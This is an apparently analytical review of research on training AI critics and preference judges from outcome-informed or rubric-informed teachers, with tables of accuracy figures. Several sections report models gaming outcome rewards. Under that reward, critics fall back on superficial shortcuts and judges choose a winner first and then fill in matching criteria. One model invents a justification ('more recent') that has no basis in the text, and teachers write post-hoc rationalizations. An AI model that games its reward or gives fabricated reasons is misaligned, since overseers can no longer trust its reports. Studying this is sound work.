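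The warning also applies to the Sampled and Revised critiques. With five possible verdicts, eight independent random guesses would include the right one 83% of the time. Gemini's eight critiques included it in only 44.4% of cases, so they must often have repeated the same wrong verdict. When one did match, its argument could have been sound, or it could have differed from Gemini's usual answer by luck, and the filter would keep it either way. Choosing the match also requires knowing the result, so even the Sampled critiques depend on information the critic doesn't have.

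The labels themselves depend on some information the critic doesn't see. Bai and colleagues ran 20 children of each parent and judged each child's improvement partly by how the other children did. Under their rule, a 5% improvement counts as a tie if the average child of that parent also improved by 5%. The critic sees only one child, so it has to learn from other examples what size of improvement is normal.

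### Reading the scores on Guided cases

The trained critics are versions of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. They were first trained to imitate Gemini's critiques, then trained with an outcome reward on about 15,700 other results. The test set has about 500 cases from each of the three groups.

The table shows results on the Guided cases. Three-way accuracy is the share of verdicts that correctly predict an improvement, a tie or a loss. The last two columns are estimates, explained below, of how often each model predicts an improvement when there is one and when there isn't.

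| Model | Three-way accuracy | Predicts "improve" for real improvements | Predicts "improve" for other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.6% | 45% | 64% |
| 9B, untrained | 34.6% | 56% | 71% |
| 9B, after imitation | 46.4% | 71% | 69% |
| 9B, after outcome reward | 52.8% | 88% | 76% |
| 35B, untrained | 25.8% | 41% | 51% |
| 35B, after imitation | 51.6% | 69% | 51% |
| 35B, after outcome reward | 56.0% | 70% | 44% |

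The 35B critic seems to have doubled its teacher's accuracy on the Guided cases, which were included because the teacher, Gemini, failed on them. A critic could beat Gemini on these cases just by having different tendencies. On a fresh attempt, Gemini gave the exact five-way verdict in only 4.6% of them, compared with 20% for random guessing. Most of its 27.6% accuracy comes from cases where it got the direction right but the size wrong. On the Sampled cases, which favour Gemini, the 35B critic scored 71.4% and Gemini 72.4%.

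Weighting the three groups by their actual shares removes this selection effect. Gemini then scores about 51%, the 9B critic 63% and the 35B critic 64%. The critics still beat Gemini, but so would a critic that always predicted an improvement. It would score 58.4%, the share of all the changes that were improvements (13.6% were ties and 28.0% were losses).

DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a general-purpose reward model that Bai and colleagues used for comparison, got 58.1% of directions and 25.3% of exact verdicts right. Always answering "big improvement" would give 58.4% and 25.4%, so the model may have done almost exactly that.

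Bai and colleagues don't report the mix of outcomes among the Guided cases, but their other scores put a lower limit on the share of improvements. If $a$ is a critic's accuracy on the yes-or-no question of whether the child improves, and $F_1$ is its F1 score on that question, the share of cases that it correctly calls improvements is

$$\frac{F_1\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F_1)}.$$

For the final 9B critic, $a=0.614$ and $F_1=0.727$, which implies that true positives make up 0.514 of the Guided cases. At least 51% of those cases are therefore improvements, so always predicting an improvement would score at least that much. The trained critics score 52.8% and 56.0%, which is hardly better.

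But accuracy alone doesn't show what the critics learned. The last two columns of the table use the same formula and assume that 58.4% of the Guided cases are improvements, as in the full data. On that assumption, Gemini and the untrained models predicted improvement more often for changes that didn't help than for changes that did. After imitation, the 9B critic's verdicts carried almost no information about whether a change helped. The final 35B critic predicted improvement for 70% of the real improvements and 44% of the other changes. That gap is at least 26 points whatever the true share of improvements, while for the final 9B critic it could be as small as 7.

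### Patterns the critic could have learned

The 35B critic must therefore have found patterns in the descriptions that Gemini missed or misread. Some may apply to machine learning in general, and others only to a particular task or parent. Bai and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test tasks or parents out of the training set. If they split the cases at random, the critic would have trained on most of the other children of each test parent, and could have learned that nearly any change to a certain parent helps.

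This kind of familiarity can make predictions much more accurate. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what a machine-learning program will print when it runs, including its score. They compared it with a baseline that used no model, only the usual score for each task. The baseline came within 5% of the true score for 55.2% of programs, compared with 18.6% for the best large model they prompted and 78.1% for the model they trained. Bai and colleagues report no such baseline.

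Bai and colleagues have some evidence that the critic's knowledge carries over to new tasks. On tasks excluded from its training, agents scored 30.4 on average without a critic, 32.1 with Gemini as the critic, and 34.2 with either trained critic. With the untrained Qwen models as critics, agents scored 32.5 and 32.7, so training added only about 1.6 points. Training contributed almost nothing to the largest gain the paper highlights, from 18.0 to 32.6 on language-model tasks, because agents reached 32.5 with the untrained 9B model.

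In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to predict the scores of proposed changes. The models got the direction right for 69% to 82% of changes, and the predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in the results. This test was easier in some ways, since the models saw the code and half of the ideas were attempts to make the score worse. Still, the results suggest that a critic could learn to predict more than Gemini did.

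Bansal and colleagues also had two models implement the same ideas separately. The results were nearly the same in 58 of 66 cases, so the outcome usually depended more on the idea than on which model wrote the code. But many changes had so little effect that whether they helped or hurt may have depended on how the data happened to be split, which can't be known from a description of the idea.

### Accuracy without reasons

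A critic can also learn to predict outcomes without learning to explain them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model two research ideas and asked which did better on a set of benchmarks. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs labelled only with the winner raised its accuracy from 51.4% to 77.0%, even though the model wrote no reasons. The improvement in Bai and colleagues' critics is therefore not evidence that their written reasons are right.

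Wen and colleagues tested whether shallow cues might explain the result, using 289 features such as how specialised an idea was. The model's accuracy averaged 81.3% when a feature pointed to the winning idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the losing one. The model therefore did not depend entirely on any one feature, but Wen and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it used spurious ones.

Plausible reasons are often easy to find for either outcome. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a program outlines organs in medical scans. The parent uses average organ positions, and the child trains a neural network from scratch on a small set of reduced images. One critique predicts that the child will lose because the network will overfit, while another predicts a big improvement because the network can adapt to each patient's anatomy. A teacher that knew the result could write whichever critique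 fitted it, and a reader who didn't know the result would have little basis for choosing between them.

### The missing comparison

Bai and colleagues did not train a critic without the Guided critiques, so their results can't show what effect those critiques had. Training on all three groups of critiques together raised overall three-way accuracy from 41.3% to 55.6% for the 9B model and from 36.4% to 60.3% for the 35B model. Some of that gain may come just from learning that most changes help.

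Studies of similar tasks give reason to doubt that written reasoning helps much. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only examples that reached the right verdict, its accuracy fell to 48.0%. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a different set of paired ideas. They counted a prediction as correct only if it was right with the ideas in either order, so random guessing scores 25%.

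| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 25.3% |
| Outcome labels only | 77.1% |
| Reasoning by GPT-5, kept if the verdict was right | 25.5% |
| The same, then outcome reward | 68.9% |
| Explanations taken from the original papers | 37.5% |
| The same, then outcome reward | 71.4% |
| Outcome reward only, with reasoning | 72.7% |

The comparison with labels is uneven, because there were over 10,000 labelled pairs but only 2,738 examples of GPT-5's reasoning and 170 explanations from papers. But outcome reward worked at least as well without the reasoning examples, so they seem to have added nothing to the final accuracy. GPT-5 wrote its reasoning without knowing the outcome, so that reasoning is comparable to the Sampled critiques. The Guided critiques could be better because they explain cases the teacher would otherwise get wrong, but they could also be worse because the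 explanations may be invented.

The closest test of writing with the answer in view used models that solve problems rather than critics. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning that a teacher had written to lead to a given answer. These models scored 44.0 on a benchmark of open-ended requests, compared with 45.2 for models trained on reasoning written without the answer.

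The damage was greater on competition mathematics, where Qwen3-8B's score fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. The training data contained little mathematics of that difficulty, which explains part of the fall. But using a teacher trained to first outline the steps in general terms raised the score to 44.2%, so the way the teacher wrote the reasoning also mattered.

Telling the teacher to hide the answer didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues measured how much seeing the answer reduced the teacher's uncertainty about each next word. When the teacher was told to conceal the answer, its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, but seeing the answer reduced its uncertainty even more. A Guided critique could likewise avoid mentioning the result while depending on it throughout.

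### Reasoning format under outcome reward

The format of the critique made a large difference once Bai and colleagues began rewarding correct verdicts. They trained one 9B critic to reason freely and another to compare the parent and child under every criterion before giving a verdict. After imitation, their three-way accuracies were similar, at 54.6% and 55.6%. After training with the reward, the free-form critic's accuracy fell to 40.3%, while the criteria-based critic's rose to 60.7%.

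Bai and colleagues found that the free-form critic's analyses became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts. The other scores they reported suggest that it also stopped distinguishing good changes from bad ones. If 58.4% of the test changes were improvements, this critic predicted improvement for about 41% of those and 40% of the other changes. The critic that used criteria predicted improvement for 88% and 64%, respectively.

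Mule and colleagues also saw reasoning deteriorate under outcome reward, but without the same loss of accuracy. The model they trained on reward alone eventually stopped writing reasons. When they penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its verdict. Another model began justifying its choices by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Training on reasoning examples before using reward prevented these failures with only one of the two reward algorithms they tried.

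Requiring a comparison under each criterion makes it harder for the critic to drop its analysis altogether, but it doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on the comparisons. Showing that it does requires other tests.

### Learning from scores during a search

Bai and colleagues kept training the critic on new measurements that the agent produced as it worked. Each round of the search tested three children, and the critic then trained on them by privileged self-distillation with reverse KL, in which the informed copy of the critic received the parent's and child's scores.

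Bai and colleagues tested self-distillation on four tasks with both sizes of critic. In all eight comparisons, the agent's final program scored higher than it did with an unchanged critic. Continued training with an outcome reward helped in only four of the eight. The amount of training also differed, because self-distillation updated the critic after every round and the outcome reward updated it after every second round. The scores measure how good the agent's programs were, not whether the critiques were sound.

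One published pair of critiques shows why that distinction matters. Both assessed a proposed change to a method for compressing a language model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The change slightly lowered the model's prediction error. Without the result, the critic predicted a tie, partly because it claimed that the change discarded a form of error compensation that, according to the description, was kept. The copy that was given the result praised the combination of methods and cited the two measured scores as part of its argument.

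The second critique is right about the outcome, and its explanation is plausible, but Bai and colleagues note that the comparison does not independently validate that explanation. The critic can learn that this kind of change has worked on this task, which may be all it needs for the next round, but it can't learn to predict those two scores exactly from a description.

Records of past experiments can give a critic similar knowledge without imitating a teacher. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), knowledge from earlier experiments raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings of new changes by 0.27. This knowledge could help more than switching models or reasoning more.

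### Running the uncertain experiments

When a critic can't predict what will happen, the agent can run the experiment. Bai and colleagues decide when to do this by sampling 16 critiques and counting their verdicts. They accept the majority verdict if at most three of the 16 differ from it, and otherwise they run the experiment.

On the test set, they report that this rule caught about 70% of the critic's errors by sending about 30% of cases to be run. These figures are surprisingly good. If 37% of verdicts are wrong, as for individual critiques by the 35B critic, then the errors caught make up 26% of all cases, so about 86% of the verdicts sent for checking would have to be wrong. Even if voting reduced the error rate to 25%, the share would be 58%. It's odd for a split vote to mean that the verdict is usually wrong, rather than just doubtful.

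Bai and colleagues also used the rule to train models that propose ideas, rewarding an idea when the critic judged it an improvement or a real run showed that it was one. About 36% of the ideas needed a real run, so 10,000 runs were enough for about 110 training steps instead of 40. The 9B proposer's average score rose from 18.8 to 25.2 with the rule, and to 19.6 when every idea was run. The 35B proposer had similar gains.

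The rule can't catch errors the critiques share, and a proposer trained on a critic's confident mistakes would learn to make more of the proposals that cause them. Ko and colleagues partly guard against this by having their agent run a program when the predictor's confidence is low and also whenever the predicted score would be a new best, so an overly optimistic prediction can't determine the final choice.

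A smaller experiment may be enough. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent a judge to choose among 15 proposed programs. The agent's average score was 0.684 with random choices, 0.711 when the judge only reasoned about the programs, and 0.729 when the judge could first run small pilot experiments. Choosing by the validation scores of all 15 programs would have given 0.748. The pilots slowed the agent down at first, but they gave the judge evidence about the outcome that it could not get by reading the proposals.

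## Preference judges taught from annotators' reasons and rubrics

No experiment can settle which of two replies to a user is better, so developers ask people to choose and train a critic to predict their choices. This critic, usually called a judge, reads the request and both replies, compares the replies in writing and names the better one. HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, also records the annotators' reasons for their choices. A teacher that sees those reasons can train a judge that sees only the request and the replies.

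An annotator's reason is partly private, but annotators may usually care about accuracy for one kind of request and brevity for another. A judge could learn this pattern from enough examples.

### Choosing a criterion and applying it

A judge has to choose the criteria that matter for a request and then apply them to the replies, and it can fail at either. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the same reply as the human annotator. o3 correctly faulted the other reply because its advertisements were too long. o3-mini also cited the limit but did not apply it. It credited the chosen reply for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading and did not check the length. o3 gave three of the annotator's four reasons,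 and o3-mini gave none.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* describes two judges that wrote the same criterion and reached opposite verdicts. The user had asked for the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One judge ran a program, counted 16 in the first reply and 13 in the second, and chose the first. The other only read the replies and chose the second in all six trials.

Choosing the wrong criteria can do even more damage. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each of 1,147 requests without seeing the replies. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the right reply 57.8% of the time with rubrics it wrote itself and 84.9% with the human ones. Six other models gained between 22 and 28 points. One user asked for code to convert every possible SQL query into another database language. Under the human rubric, a reply gets credit for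 admitting that this is unrealistic and handling a stated subset. The model wrote a rubric that accepted the request as stated, so the same reply loses credit for being incomplete.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse reply was longer or better formatted. Judges still made some errors with the human rubrics. One noted that a reply lacked the complete code its rubric required, but chose that reply because it explained the problem better.

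### A teacher that has read the annotator's reason

In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on HelpSteer3 by privileged self-distillation with reverse KL. The judge writes a comparison of two replies, and its teacher is a slowly updated copy of itself whose prompt also includes the annotator's one- or two-sentence reason.

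To see where the reason made a difference, Hong and colleagues analysed 102 comparisons written by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. About four tokens in each comparison name a criterion, and these account for 0.4% of all tokens but 11.1% of the distillation loss. Longer passages that name and define criteria account for 16.7% of tokens and 44.4% of the loss. The reason therefore affects the teacher's probabilities much more where the judge is choosing criteria than elsewhere.

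Still, more than half of the loss comes from outside those passages. An annotator's reason usually reveals which reply they preferred, so some of the training may push the judge towards a verdict without teaching it a criterion.

Hong and colleagues then separated two ways in which the reason can change the teacher's probabilities. They define the entropy shift at position $t$ as

$$\Delta H_t=H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)-H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\big),$$

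where $s_t$ is everything the judge has read and written so far, $z$ is the annotator's reason and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the model is about that token. Suppose the judge gives four criteria equal probability, which is an entropy of 2 bits. If the reason leads the teacher to give one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the teacher's entropy is about 0.24 bits and the shift is 1.76 bits.

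Hong and colleagues call a large positive shift "sharpening". In one comparison of two explanations of computer code, the judge spreads its probability over several criteria it could name. The annotator wrote that one reply "correctly includes" something, and the teacher, which sees this reason, gives "Correctness" a probability of 97%.

Spreading is a large negative shift. In a comparison of two stories, the judge gives "Originality" a probability of 83%. The annotator cared about verifiable facts, and a teacher given this reason divides its probability among alternatives including "Correctness" and "Fidelity". The reason makes the teacher less certain than the judge because it casts doubt on "Originality".

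As a control, Hong and colleagues gave the teacher the reason from an unrelated example. At sharpened positions, the similarity between the teacher's most likely criterion and the annotator's criteria fell from 0.713 to 0.647, where 1 means identical. At spread positions, the average similarity of the teacher's ten most likely criteria fell from 0.646 to 0.610. Both differences are statistically clear, so the particular reason does affect the teacher's criteria, but most of the similarity remains even with the wrong reason.

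### Training on fewer positions

Hong and colleagues suspected that the sharpened positions were less useful, so they also trained judges with a mask that removes the 70% of positions with the highest entropy shifts from each comparison. These judges trained only on the remaining positions. The table shows the accuracy of the 30B judges on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks they had not trained on.

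| Test | Outcome reward | Plain distillation | Masked distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.07 | 76.74 | 80.53 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 79.68 | 76.56 | 80.07 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 95.59 | 94.45 | 95.63 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.79 | 78.53 | 79.16 |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.00 | 86.26 | 85.66 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.43 | 81.42 | 84.15 |
| Precise instructions (RewardBench 2) | 42.50 | 40.62 | 48.75 |
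| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.44 | 87.33 | 88.44 |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 |

Plain distillation did no better overall than rewarding correct verdicts. It gained on chat, factuality and focus, where Hong and colleagues argue that the hard part is knowing what to prioritise, but it lost on code and mathematics. Masking raised the average by 2.3 points and recovered some or all of those losses.

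The judges trained by distillation were also better at picking creative writing. Each judge chose the best of eight pieces in a knockout tournament, and another model compared the winners with reference pieces. The winners beat the references 55.6% of the time when the judge had trained on outcome reward, 61.2% with plain distillation and 63.2% with masking.

Hong and colleagues interpret sharpening as training the judge to memorise a particular name for a criterion, and spreading as teaching it what the criterion means. Their experiments measure neither memorisation nor understanding, but they do show that it matters which positions are removed for the 30B judge. Five other masks that removed the same share of positions gave averages between 78.61 and 79.73, all below the 80.17 of plain distillation. One removed positions at random, and another reversed the rule by keeping the positions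 with the highest shifts.

The results for a 4-billion-parameter judge support the interpretation less well. Plain distillation averaged 77.70, the reversed mask 78.35 and the original mask 79.04. If sharpened positions mainly taught the judge to memorise words, the reversed mask, which trains on little else, should have scored below plain distillation.

Hong and colleagues also counted the criteria that the 30B judges used in 900 comparisons, grouping names with similar meanings. The masked judge used 4 more distinct criteria than the plain one under loose grouping and 26 more under strict grouping. They consider this consistent with their interpretation. But using more criteria doesn't show that the judge understands them better or chooses the right one for each request.

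The imitation gap suggests another explanation for why masking helps. A teacher that spreads its probability over several relevant criteria is closer to the average the judge can learn than a teacher that is certain of one criterion. The mask may therefore work by removing targets the judge could never match. Both explanations predict that masking sharpened positions will help, so the benchmark scores can't distinguish between them.

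### A privileged rubric and a separate judge

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured a judge's choice of criteria separately from its application of them. Their judge lists criteria, marks each as favouring reply A, reply B or neither, and then gives a final preference. If the reward depended only on that preference, a judge could pick A because it is longer, mark every criterion in A's favour to match, and earn the full reward.

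STEP-GRM first fine-tunes a Qwen3 model on 20,000 evaluations by a much larger model. It then uses reinforcement learning that combines the usual outcome reward with two other signals.

The first is privileged self-distillation from a copy of the judge that has a reference rubric in its prompt. It reinforces the tokens that the rubric makes more likely, with a weight of

$$g_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5\Delta_t}},$$

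where $\Delta_t$ is the log-probability with the rubric minus the log-probability without it. A token that the rubric makes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.97, and one that it makes half as likely gets 0.03.

The second signal comes from a separate 4-billion-parameter model, which Chen and colleagues train to judge one criterion at a time and then freeze. It receives the request, both replies and a single criterion from the judge's list, but not the other criteria or the final preference. The judge's reward is the share of its criterion-level judgments that match this model's. If the judge marks all five criteria in favour of A and the separate model agrees on three, the reward is 0.6.

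Chen and colleagues tested the judges on HelpSteer3 comparisons for which people had written detailed feedback. Process consistency measures how well the judge's criteria match the points people raised. Criterion accuracy is the share of judgments on the matching criteria that were correct.

| Training | Final preference | Process consistency | Criterion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
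| Outcome reward only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Outcome reward and privileged rubric | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Outcome reward and separate judge | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| All three | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Training on outcome reward alone made the judge's final preferences more accurate but degraded the steps leading up to them. When Chen and colleagues left out the separate model's reward but kept tracking that model's agreement with the judge, agreement fell sharply during training while the outcome reward kept rising. This is what we would expect if the judge were increasingly choosing a winner first and then filling in criteria to match.

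Of the two added signals, the privileged rubric mainly improved process consistency and the separate judge mainly improved criterion accuracy. The rubric raised process consistency by 5.0 points without the separate judge and 6.5 with it, but raised criterion accuracy by only 2.2 and 2.4. The judge raised criterion accuracy by 9.1 points without the rubric and 9.3 with it, but raised process consistency by only 1.3 and 2.8.

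The rubric had surprisingly little effect on criterion accuracy. The teacher's prompt lists the criteria and states which reply each one favours, so the teacher had the right answer for every criterion in the rubric, but distillation passed on little of this information. With the rubric but no separate judge, the trained judge was still less accurate on individual criteria than it had been after fine-tuning.

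The distillation loss had a weight of 0.1, while the outcome and criterion rewards each had a weight of 1, so giving the rubric more weight might have had a larger effect. The comparison is also limited because criterion accuracy leaves out any criterion that people didn't mention, and each judge is scored on a different set of matches.

The separate judge may not be fully independent either. It isn't given the final preference, but it learned from the large model's evaluations, which contained both judgments on individual criteria and a final preference. If the large model skewed its judgments to fit its preference, the separate judge could have learned to favour the same replies.

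Even the best judge recovered few of the points people made. If process consistency is roughly the share of those points that a judge found, multiplying it by criterion accuracy gives the share it both found and judged correctly. That share is about 15% for the judge trained with outcome reward alone, 18% with either added signal, and 23% with both. All of these judges still picked the preferred reply at least 74% of the time.

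### Exceptions in the results

The two experiments suggest that a judge mainly learns what to look at from privileged reasons, and needs another training signal to learn to apply a criterion carefully. This fits Chen and colleagues' measurements well, but Hong and colleagues' benchmark scores only partly.

Outcome reward seems to supply the other signal in one experiment but not the other. It gave the best score on RewardBench 2 mathematics, but in STEP-GRM it made criterion-level judgments worse. The number of criteria may explain the difference. In mathematics, correctness is often the only criterion that matters, so rewarding the right verdict also rewards applying that criterion properly. A judge that weighs five criteria can misjudge several and still pick the right reply.

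The mathematics result is also weaker than it looks. RewardBench 2 has only 183 mathematics questions, and the three 30B judges got 160, 149 and 154 of them right. On RM-Bench mathematics, their scores were within 1.2 points of each other.

The masked judge did best on the test of following precise instructions, such as a word limit, with 48.75% against 42.50% for outcome reward. This was unexpected, because following such instructions should depend mostly on applying a criterion carefully. Masking also improved the small judge's score on that test, but lowered its score on focus from 80.20% to 77.78%, although focus is supposed to depend on choosing the right criterion.

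Results on safety are also mixed. In *RubricBench*, human rubrics raised one judge's accuracy on safety from 25.3% to 91.3%, so choosing the right criteria seems to matter a great deal for safety. On RewardBench 2 safety, annotators' reasons helped the 4B judge, which scored 89.11% with masked distillation and 83.78% with outcome reward, but the 30B judge did better with outcome reward.

The benefit also depends on what the teacher reads. To train the 4B judge, Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a rubric for every training example, on average 7.7 times as long as the annotator's reason. With plain distillation, the rubric-trained judge scored 61.68% on factuality, compared with 68.42% for annotators' reasons and 62.74% for outcome reward. A short reason names only what decided the case, whereas Hong and colleagues suggest that the rubrics added criteria that had little to do with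 the annotator's preference.

Developers can also use annotators' reasons without showing them to a teacher. Wang and colleagues had a program compare the judge's list of reasons with the annotator's and multiplied the score by the outcome reward, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earned nothing. The judge's agreement with human reasons reached 37%, compared with 25% under outcome reward alone.

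On RM-Bench, a 30B judge trained this way scored 87.10, close to the 87.76 scored by Hong and colleagues' masked judge. It did better on code (84.40 against 80.07) and worse on chat (74.90 against 80.53). The two projects used different training setups, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, reasons seem to have helped more with code here, which goes against the idea that they help mainly with subjective requests.

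A judge still needs to solve the problem under either kind of supervision. STEP-GRM's 4B judge scored 71.9% on RM-Bench mathematics, while Hong and colleagues' 4B judges all scored about 94%. The judges used different versions of Qwen3, but they also had different instructions. Hong and colleagues told theirs to solve the problem themselves when correctness mattered, and allowed them four times as many tokens as STEP-GRM did. STEP-GRM's separate judge gives only a one- or two-sentence reason for each judgment, which leaves little room to check a derivation.

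### Teachers with less to read

A teacher's additional information can be the same across examples. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives its teachers general criteria for each subject, such as checking derivations in mathematics and functional correctness in code. A judge that recognises the subject can learn these criteria completely, so they add nothing to the imitation gap.

The teacher can even have less information than the student. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies judges that score a reply on a whole rubric at once. This takes less computation than judging each item separately, but the other items affect the verdict. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with up to 32 criteria each, Qwen3-32B's verdicts on every item matched across the two formats in only 36% of conversations. Changing the order of the items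 alone could reverse a verdict.

The paper's method, SARA (self-anchored rubric alignment), is also a form of self-distillation. The student writes an analysis of the reply under every item in the rubric, and the teacher reads each analysis with only that item in its prompt. The teacher's advantage here is that it has no other items to distract it.

This removes the obstacle a judge faces when its teacher has read a private reason, because the student's prompt contains everything the teacher sees. A student with enough capacity could match the teacher exactly by learning to ignore the other items. SARA greatly improved consistency in most tests. On ResearchQA, which covers scientific questions, Qwen3-8B gave the same scores in both formats for 59% of answers, up from 22%. A version of Qwen3-14B trained on those questions also became more consistent on general instructions it had not trained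 on. But on HealthBench, Qwen3-32B's consistency stayed at 36%.

The judge's text also became more even-handed. In one example, an untrained judge rated how well a reply about business ethics was supported. When it saw only that item, it gave the reply 3 out of 5 and noted that the idea was accurate but lacked a citation. With two other items in the prompt, it gave 2 out of 5 and wrote that there was no factual evidence at all. After training with SARA, the judge gave 3 out of 5 with all three items present.

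Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and SARA has no outside information to correct them. The paper therefore compared verdicts on HealthBench with those of GPT-4.1, which is only another model. When the models judged all items together, Qwen3-14B's agreement with GPT-4.1 rose slightly, from 79.5% to 80.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 72.6% to 75.5%, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 77.3% to 73.1%.

Qwen3-8B had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it saw all the items (77.3%) than when it saw one at a time (72.9%), so SARA was training it towards the verdicts that were less accurate by GPT-4.1's standard. The paper acknowledges that related items can provide useful context. For instance, an item about whether a reply recommends urgent care might alert the judge to a symptom that matters for another item. SARA trains the judge to ignore that context along with the distractions.

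## What answer-informed teachers do to a model's expressed doubt

A critic should sometimes say that it cannot tell whether an answer is right. A teacher with the answer in its prompt rarely has reason to say this, and several experiments have examined how such a teacher affects a student's expressions of doubt. The experiments all trained models to solve problems, mostly in mathematics, so any conclusion about critics is an inference.

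Most of the students are thinking models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" appear throughout that reasoning, often just before the model rechecks a step or tries another approach. A teacher that can see a solution gives these words a low probability. Under privileged self-distillation, the student learns to drop them too, although it cannot see a solution.

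### Why the signal falls on words of doubt

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, analyse the training signal one token at a time. When the student writes token $y_t$, reverse-KL training raises or lowers its probability according to

$$u_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the problem, $z$ is the hidden solution, $y_{<t}$ is the attempt so far and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities. They identify this quantity as the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution. It is positive if seeing the solution makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

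Suppose a student working on the earlier derivative problem has just reached 14, the correct answer. It gives "So" a 70% probability as the next word, "Wait" 20% and everything else 10%. The teacher, which is given the answer, assigns them 88%, 2% and 10%. The signal is $\log_2(0.88/0.70)\approx 0.33$ bits for "So" and $\log_2(0.02/0.20)\approx -3.3$ bits for "Wait". If the student writes "Wait" here, training strongly discourages it.

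That does no harm here, because the attempt is right. But knowing the answer should also make a teacher doubt wrong attempts more. Suppose 20% of the attempts that look like this one to the student are wrong, and the teacher writes "Wait" after 92% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Its average rate is $0.2\times 0.92+0.8\times 0.02=0.20$, the same as the student's. A student that learned this average would doubt as often as before. Mutual information therefore explains which tokens get a strong signal, but it doesn't by itself predict that doubt will decline, which also requires the teacher to fail to object when the attempt is wrong.

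Real teachers do sometimes fail in this way. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) prints an attempt at a geometry problem in which a 1.7-billion-parameter student writes "But wait" before reaching a wrong answer. An 8-billion-parameter teacher with access to the answer gave "wait" about 1/140 of the probability the student did. Without the answer, the same teacher favoured such words. This is a single example, but it fits Maniparambil and colleagues' finding that a reference solution in the prompt did little to make a model react specifically to errors. A likely reason is that models learn to write "wait" from writers who don't have the answer, so a model with a solution in its prompt writes like someone who does, even when the attempt has gone wrong.

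Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in attempts at competition problems. The informed teacher lowered the probability of "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively", and raised that of words such as "Given" and "holds". Adding self-distillation to GRPO then gave worse results than GRPO alone for all five models they tested. Qwen3-8B averaged 22.7% on five mathematics tests before this training, 57.4% after GRPO alone, and 30.6% after GRPO with self-distillation. Training the model away from the informed teacher's preferences worked better than GRPO alone, which supports their account.

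### Shorter and more confident solutions

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much a model's expressed doubt depends on the information it is given. They took 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek thinking model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They had the model solve the problems again with different amounts of help and counted how often it used any of ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column below divides their count by the average response length.

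| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A final write-up without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A solution the model wrote after seeing the full one | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

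With only the final write-up, the model expressed doubt almost as often as it did with no help, though it was right much more often. Expressions of doubt became rare only when the model had a complete line of reasoning to follow.

To test whether the change in style matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct solutions it had written unaided and, separately, on 800 correct solutions it had written with the full solution in view. Training on the unaided solutions lowered its score on AIME 2024, a 30-question high-school competition, only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the guided solutions lowered it to 20.2%. On MATH500, a much easier test, training on the guided solutions lowered the score from 92.2% to 65.5%.

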